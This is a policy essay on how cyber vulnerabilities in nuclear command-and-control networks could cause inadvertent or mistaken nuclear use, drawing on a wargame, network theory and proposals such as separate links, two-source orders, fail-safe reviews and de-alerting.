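Suspicion of a cyber attack can also last longer than a false missile warning. When no missiles land, everyone knows the warning was false. But a skilled intruder might leave no trace, so a government that finds nothing wrong with its network may still believe someone is inside.

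### The same outage in peacetime and in a crisis

Acton expects governments in a crisis to assume the worst about ambiguous signs. He adds that operators are especially tempted to blame hackers if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible for a breakdown. But Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen its effect, shows that even an unbiased analyst would read the same outage differently in a crisis.

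Suppose an important communication link fails. If the enemy had attacked the link that day, the probability of such an outage would be 0.5. If not, an ordinary fault would cause one with probability 0.01. These figures are invented. If *a* is the probability of an attack that the analyst would have given before the outage, the probability afterwards is:

0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*))

In peacetime, the analyst thinks an attack on any given day is very unlikely, so *a* = 0.001. After the outage, the probability of an attack is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00999), or about 5 percent. In a crisis, the analyst might start with *a* = 0.05. The same outage then raises the probability to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72 percent.

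The equipment behaved identically in both cases, and the analyst made no error in either. But the calculation depends on accurate inputs, and a crisis may change more than one of them. If crews worked the equipment so hard that faults became five times as common, the probability of an attack would be only about 34 percent. An analyst who still used the peacetime fault rate would greatly overestimate that probability.

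Further evidence can reverse the conclusion. Suppose technicians find a loose circuit card, which they would expect to find after half of all faults but after only one attack in 100. The probability of an attack then drops from 72 percent back to about 5 percent. In the 2010 Wyoming outage, however, the investigators' report on the loose card is dated more than three weeks after the failure.

An attack on a link also does not necessarily mean that a nuclear strike is coming. If one such attack in ten were the start of a nuclear strike, a 72 percent chance of an attack would imply about a 7 percent chance of a strike. Entanglement makes an attack much more likely but less alarming, because an enemy fighting a conventional war has a reason to attack a link that carries both conventional and nuclear orders, but little reason to attack one that carries only nuclear orders.

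### A game with 580 players

Bayes' rule cannot predict how leaders would respond to a 7 percent chance of a nuclear strike, or to a weakness they had discovered in their own network. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how people respond to such weaknesses. The game involved 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, some 15 percent described themselves as cyber experts, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

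Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed border region, declares the region its own and says it will defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option." In the second, it invades Our State and mobilizes its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions, and each player then filled in a survey.

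The researchers randomly varied what the teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams had an exploit against Other State's NC3, some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable to an exploit held by Other State, some had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms. In both cases, the attack had a high probability of success and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

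| Share of all teams that | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert | 33% | 81% |
| Used nuclear weapons | 0% | 9% |
| Used a cyber exploit against NC3 | 16% | 69% |

Only 97 teams played the second scenario. The 69 percent figure may be slightly too high. It represents 67 teams, but the published breakdowns by location, age and gender each add up to 60 teams, or 62 percent.

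The overall rise mainly shows that players took stronger action when the enemy invaded. Comparing the four kinds of team shows the effect of the cyber weapons more clearly.

| What the team had | On alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

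All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. About half of all the teams had one, so if having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is about 0.5⁹, or one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much weaker evidence because only a few teams account for it.

### Why fear restrained the players

No team's plan linked nuclear use to a fear that the enemy would disable its weapons, although many strategists had expected a government that doubted its own network to strike first for that reason. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work, and a team that is unsure it can launch has little reason to start a nuclear exchange. This result fits Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion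 that bad news may encourage compromise.

An exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. These results make it seem less likely that states will agree to leave each other's nuclear networks alone.

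Players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many considered it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. But teams often paired it with more violent plans. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four did not include it.

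The players also interpreted the same cautious wording about the exploit and the vulnerability inconsistently. They tended to trust their own exploit and to think they could fix their own vulnerability. Some planned to patch it, although their instructions said it was unclear how to mitigate it. Schneider and her colleagues interpret the results as evidence that overconfidence is more dangerous than uncertainty.

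Fear of a vulnerability did lead some teams to take a different kind of risk. They gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that a cyber attack could not prevent a response. One team ordered its commanders to use nuclear weapons if it suffered either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, commanders who mistook a loose circuit card for a cyber attack could start a nuclear war.

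The game is limited evidence about how real leaders would act. The players knew nobody would die. They made one plan per scenario, with no live opponent to respond to it, and the two states were equally strong. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit powerful, and they acknowledge that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralized network with few backups. Real leaders might trust a real exploit much less, or hear about it from an agency eager to use it.

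The game also did not test Acton's argument. Players learned about a vulnerability from a handout, and no warning system failed while they were deciding what to do. The results show how people respond to a known weakness, not how they would respond if they suddenly lost contact with 50 missiles and had to guess why.

### How the shape of a network matters

In 2026, Schneider proposed that the effect of a cyber weakness depends on the structure of the network around it. A network is made up of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. She predicted a different danger for each of four kinds of network.

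| | A few large nodes with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a separate nuclear network has only a few hubs, an attacker can be confident about what it will hit and how much damage it will do, which makes a first strike tempting. If conventional forces share those hubs, an enemy in a conventional war has a reason to attack them and may unintentionally cripple nuclear command. In a large shared network, losing one node does little damage, but the network may be so complex that its own operators misunderstand what is happening.

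American warning sensors used to belong to a small, separate network of specialized satellites. Many more sensors now contribute, so the loss of one matters less, and they often serve conventional forces too. But their data now pass through a few large processing centers. Command posts are also few, because adding more would make it harder to control who can order a launch, even though it would make the network harder to destroy.

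Schneider draws on percolation theory, which describes how networks fall apart, but does not give its formulas. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the share of nodes that a large network can lose at random before it breaks into disconnected pieces:

1 − 1/(*K* − 1)

*K* is the average of the squared number of links per node, divided by the average number of links per node. In a standard random network with an average of four links per node, the average of the squares is 4² + 4 = 20, so *K* is 20/4 = 5. The network breaks up after losing 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or about 75 percent, of its nodes. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, gives a shorter rule for this kind of network, 1 − 1/(average number of links). With an average of two links per node, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Cohen and colleagues put the threshold above 99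 percent for the physical structure of the internet, which has many small nodes and a few very large hubs.

The formula assumes that both the links and the losses are random, so it is badly misleading for a star, in which one hub connects every other node. Losing the hub alone cuts every connection, and a real attacker would choose it. Yet for a hub with 100 others around it, *K* is 50.5, and the formula suggests that the star could lose 98 percent of its nodes. *Network robustness and fragility* confirms that networks like the internet can survive the random loss of most of their nodes but are relatively fragile if someone removes the best-connected ones.

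In 1961, a failure cut Strategic Air Command off from its warning network. The connections resembled a star network, because supposedly separate lines reportedly met at one relay station. Percolation theory describes whether nodes remain connected, but not whether the information they exchange is true. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's lines were working when they carried false reports of missiles.

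Schneider also takes false information seriously. In the interview, she recalled being alarmed as a young officer in South Korea by something moving south on her screen. A more experienced colleague explained that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so she could ignore one part of the picture and trust the rest. With today's many sensors, she said, she would have to believe everything or nothing. Even a small manipulation of data might therefore make officers distrust a whole warning system, or believe it when they should not.

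Schneider's theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real nuclear network. Her article describes inadvertent and accidental use as perhaps more likely than deliberate use. In the interview, though, she said she had become increasingly convinced that the greater danger was deliberate escalation by a state sure of its enemy's weaknesses.

### The record of ordinary cyber operations

Many researchers doubt that cyber operations cause escalation at all. Schneider's article reviews collections of real cases, studies of conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. None found that cyber operations made crises more violent, and some found that they calmed crises. Researchers have suggested several reasons: the physical damage is usually limited, people seem to react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bombed building, and a cyber operation can give a government a way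 to respond without using force.

In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) disputes political scientist Joshua Rovner's argument that states use cyber capabilities publicly and suffer little backlash.

The record is good evidence about the operations it covers, and it gives reason to doubt that any serious cyber attack will escalate to war. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear command networks, because it includes no confirmed case of one. Governments may also have avoided the targets most likely to provoke retaliation, which would partly explain why the record shows so little escalation.

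The wargame gives some reason to doubt that such caution would last. Many players attacked the enemy's nuclear network because they considered a cyber attack a mild option. Leaders who concluded from years of ordinary hacking that cyber attacks are mild might use that to justify attacking a nuclear network, the one kind of operation the record does not cover.

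## What would reduce the risk?

Engineers can make a nuclear command network harder to disrupt or feed false information, and governments can change their plans so that a disruption is less likely to lead to war. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that both are necessary, because technical measures alone cannot give leaders enough confidence in these systems. Many of the proposals reduce reliability, because a safeguard that stops a false order can delay or block a real one.

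### Different links, not just more links

Identical backups offer little protection against common-cause failures such as the one at F.E. Warren in 2010, so Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend diverse systems instead. Their suggestions include keeping some nondigital systems, reducing complexity and buying from a wider range of suppliers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one design, and that the designs share no flaws.

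| Links | Attacker can disable all of them | Attacker can get into at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the same design | 10% | 10% |
| Two of different designs | 1% | 19% |
| Three of different designs | 0.1% | 27% |

A second design makes losing all the links ten times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance that the attacker gets in somewhere. That tradeoff suits launch orders, which need only one working link and carry codes that protect them against forgery. It suits secret design data less well, because a single leak compromises the data.

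Each design also needs its own spare parts, tests and specialists, and the Air Force already has trouble finding people who can repair its old message system. More seriously, designs that look different may share a weakness. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 separate versions of a simple missile defense program. They ran each version on a million test cases and found that different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Hardware can have the same problem. In 1961, lines that were supposed to be separate reportedly met at one relay station. Before counting two links as independent, engineers have to trace both from end to end, including their power supplies and software.

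### A force kept apart

In 2013, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to separate some conventional forces from its general networks so that the president could respond to a catastrophic cyber attack without using nuclear weapons. It gave the example of 20 aircraft, identified by tail number, out of a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would have no nuclear role, and the most sensitive systems would have their own command links and simplified reserve operating systems. The board did not prescribe the same separation for nuclear forces.

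Separating nuclear communications from other networks would give intruders fewer ways in. It would also address James Acton's concern about entanglement, since an enemy could attack conventional communications without affecting nuclear ones.

The board estimated that protecting the nuclear deterrent and creating the separate conventional force would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. That minimum is about 3 percent of the average annual cost the Congressional Budget Office expects for NC3. The board expected isolated forces to be slightly less capable than others in peacetime, because they lose the support of the wider network, but far more capable during a cyber attack.

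Nuclear and conventional communications are hard to keep separate, even in plans. The board's own outline of the conventional force relied partly on the nuclear network's most survivable communications and included emergency messages for conventional strikes modeled on nuclear ones. This would have protected the bombers by entangling nuclear and conventional communications. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have more recently discussed integrating the two and have sought to use commercial systems in future NC3. If Jacquelyn Schneider's theory is right, a separate nuclear network would also need many hubs to avoid tempting an enemy to strike first, and that is the most expensive design.

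A later Defense Science Board study proposed a cheaper rule, that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. Designers would have to justify each connection before adding it. Following this rule is cheap while a system such as Sentinel's command network is still being designed, but much more expensive once crews depend on the connection.

### Checking every user and device

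Many networks check people and devices when they connect and then largely trust them. This may help explain why Pentagon red teams in 2023 generally succeeded once they were inside a network. The alternative, called zero trust, is to check the user's identity and permissions and the device's condition at every request. The Pentagon adopted this strategy for its networks in 2022. Zero trust limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password or an infected laptop, but it helps much less against a tampered chip inside an approved device or a disloyal employee who does nothing unusual.

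Every check can also turn away someone legitimate. If a message has to pass ten checks, and each wrongly refuses one valid request in 1,000, the chance of a wrongful refusal is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

These figures are invented, but Strategic Command gives one of its radio links the top rating only if the link's failure rate is 1 percent or less.

If an attack cuts equipment off from the computer that checks requests, the equipment must either accept requests unchecked, which an intruder could exploit, or refuse them, which could block a valid order. Continuous checking therefore seems better suited to planning, maintenance and monitoring networks than to the last link to a missile crew. The crew can already use its sealed codes to authenticate an order without contacting a distant server.

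### The price of a second source

Requiring two sources for an order, as the Navy reportedly did for unexpected launch orders to submarines, protects against an intruder who controls one channel. Suppose that a false order has a probability *a* = 0.0001 of passing the checks on any one channel, and that a valid order has a probability *f* = 0.02 of failing on it. Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats the channels as independent. If the crew needs both channels to agree, a false order gets through with probability:

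*a*² = 0.00000001

The chance that the crew cannot confirm a valid order is:

1 − (1 − *f*)² = 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

Requiring a second source makes a false order 10,000 times less likely to succeed and a lost order about twice as likely. This seems worthwhile in peacetime, since an enemy deterred by a 98 percent chance of retaliation would hardly be tempted by 96 percent. But the network might have to work after an attack, and if damage or jamming raised *f* to 0.3, the crew would fail to confirm a valid order about half the time. The enemy would also need to block only one of the two channels to stop a valid order.

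A third channel solves much of this problem if the crew accepts any two that agree.

| What the crew requires | False order accepted | Valid order lost, normal conditions | Valid order lost, damaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 30% |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 100 million | 4% | 51% |
| Any two of three channels | 3 in 100 million | 0.1% | 22% |

With three channels, valid orders get through more reliably than with one, and forgery remains almost as hard as with two. But the third channel must be independent of the others. If one in every 100 false orders that passed the first channel came from an insider who could also pass the second, the chance of a false order passing both would rise from one in 100 million to about one in a million. The crew would also need time to receive and compare the messages. A submarine at sea usually has that time, but a missile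 crew under orders to launch before its silos are destroyed may not.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive review of how a state prevents accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. The United States has carried out two, the first in the early 1990s, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The first review led to at least one change, according to *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network (Berghofer, 2025). In the late 1990s, the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

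Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the defense act for fiscal year 2022. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the law required the secretary of defense to charter an independent advisory committee. The committee was to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack warning system, and to look for ways to prevent cyber and other risks from leading to unauthorized or inadvertent use. The review was therefore broader and more independent than the commanders' yearly cyber assessments.

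The committee finished in 2024, but its findings are not public. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had said nothing about them, and assumed that Congress had not been briefed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that Congress did receive a briefing. The organization worked with Congress to obtain the review, so it was well placed to know. The briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote. Neither source says what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon has acted on it.

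A review costs far less than new satellites or missiles, but it reduces risk only if someone carries out its recommendations. The Air Force never fully followed advice from 1998 that might have prevented the outage at F.E. Warren. Secrecy makes such neglect hard to notice. The Pentagon could publish how many recommendations it had accepted and completed without describing any of them. Berghofer cites France as evidence that some openness is possible, because the French defense code publicly explains who is responsible for the security of the country's nuclear weapons and keeps that chain of responsibility separate from the one that would carry out an order.

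In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews, informed by AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that people make the important judgments. She argues that AI may invalidate all three assumptions. She also notes that developers of advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so a useful panel would need both groups.

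Such a review is hard to keep current. Thirty years passed between the two American reviews, but a supplier may replace an AI model within months. A panel could approve a planning tool and find a year later that staff were using a different model under the same name. Reviewers would have to specify which changes require a new check, such as a different model or a new connection to warning data.

Other governments have moved slowly. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes workshops with nongovernmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but lists none in Russia. According to Berghofer, French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their arrangements as specific to France. In February 2026, a group of former ministers, generals and other experts signed the network's *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized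 Use of a Nuclear Weapon*, which called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. They stressed that a state can do this alone, without a treaty or verification. That makes a review easier to start, but other countries cannot tell whether it was thorough.

### More time to decide

The measures so far all depend on finding a weakness or confining its effects. Taking missiles off high alert would prevent the president from launching them within minutes, which would reduce the danger from a false warning whether it came from a hacker, a faulty chip or a training tape.

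In a 2017 essay reprinted by Gulf News, Bruce Blair wrote that a president has only three to six minutes to respond to an apparent nuclear attack, and that hackers might corrupt the warning data. He wanted the United States and Russia to take their strategic missiles off alert as a stopgap, but preferred to eliminate silo-based missiles. In 2015, a commission of Blair's organization, Global Zero, had also called for the two countries to take their weapons off alert in stages. Its chairman, General James Cartwright, had been responsible for US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command.

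There is a precedent for taking nuclear weapons off alert. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush did so with American bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. The bombers have not returned to continuous alert. But Bush acted as the Cold War was ending, and he left the newer missiles ready to launch.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that if one side began putting them back on alert in a later crisis, the other might take this as preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that reducing alert rates could give an adversary an incentive to attack before the United States had finished restoring them. Cyber attacks could make this worse, because restoring the force would require orders, technicians and working equipment at hundreds of silos, and an enemy could try to disrupt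 any of them.

Supporters can answer that submarines at sea would survive such an attack and could retaliate, so the enemy would gain little by striking the silos first. This argument is persuasive if submarine communications keep working and the submarines stay ready to fire.

The disagreement can be reduced to three quantities. Let *m* be the yearly probability of a mistaken launch that taking missiles off alert would prevent. Let *c* be the yearly probability of a crisis in which both sides restore their alert, and *r* the added probability that doing so causes a nuclear war. Taking missiles off alert is safer if:

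*m* > *cr*

If such a crisis came once in 20 years and the race added a 1 percent chance of war, *cr* would be 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000 a year. These values are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *c*, *r* or *m*. Past false alarms show that *m* is above zero, but not that it is above one in 2,000. Negotiators could lower *r* by agreeing on slow, visible steps for restoring alert, which is a reason to prefer a joint measure to a unilateral one.

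A president could also keep the missiles ready but give up the plan to launch them on warning. This needs no new equipment and avoids a race to put missiles back on alert. However, an enemy could not see the change, and a frightened president could reverse it in a moment.

The study group for Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's report debated a compromise called "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order retaliation to begin after a set delay, such as ten hours, perhaps only if officials confirmed that a nuclear attack had occurred. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order. Supporters thought this would preserve deterrence while leaving time to discover a mistake. Others feared that a president might order an attack more readily if the order could be reversed, that the cancellation might not get through, or that a leak might provoke the enemy to strike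 first. The cancellation is the weakest point because it would have to travel through the same network that produced the false warning.

### Agreements to leave nuclear networks alone

Blair wanted rival powers to put nuclear networks off limits to cyber intrusion, while Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer proposed a narrower pledge not to attack the communications that support a country's nuclear deterrent. Their pledge would still allow a government to spy on the other side's network, and the victim might mistake the spying for sabotage. Banning intrusion altogether would remove that ambiguity, but it would require intelligence agencies to give up much more.

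According to the Defense Science Board, gaining access to a network can take months or years, so a government that withdrew in peacetime could not count on getting back in during a war. A ban would also remove a source of reassurance along with the danger, since a spy inside a network may learn that the other side is not preparing to attack.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a no-attack pledge "essentially impossible to verify." Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but an exploit is only knowledge and a few files. Inspectors searching for hidden code would need access to the network the pledge was meant to protect, and a government would be foolish to grant it.

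Entanglement would also make it hard to agree on which systems the pledge covered. If it included a satellite that also carries conventional orders, each side would have to leave a useful military target alone in wartime. A government might even route conventional messages through protected satellites to shield them from attack. If the pledge left out shared systems, it would exclude those most likely to be attacked. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that countries could instead agree to separate nuclear and conventional systems and warn that any attack on the nuclear ones would have serious consequences. Separating them would require a long effort to find and remove unintended connections.

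They still see value in a rule that nobody can verify. Officials who knew about it might think harder before approving an operation, and a government that found an intruder might suspect a terrorist group before it suspected a rival state. But a state that broke the rule could use that assumption to avoid blame. In Schneider's wargame, most teams that held an exploit used it in a severe crisis, which suggests that leaders would be most tempted to break the rule then.

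Both proposals, published in 2017 and 2018, treated such an agreement as something still to be negotiated, and outsiders cannot know whether any governments have since reached one privately. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a narrower promise to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Notification is easier to agree on than abstention because neither side has to give up a weapon or a source of intelligence, but a government that reports interference also reveals that it has detected the intruder.

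In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, proposed that the United States talk to Russia and China about the cyber uncertainties in nuclear command and warning, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The prospects for a formal treaty have since worsened. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor and that the year's main nonproliferation conference ended without an agreed document. It suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems might be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements, because concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation.

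Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also recommend international cooperation on early warning, which the United States and Russia briefly tried. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined Americans at an Air Force base in Colorado to watch warning data together, in case the Year 2000 computer bug produced a false alarm. In June 2000, the two governments agreed to set up a permanent joint center in Moscow, but they never opened it.
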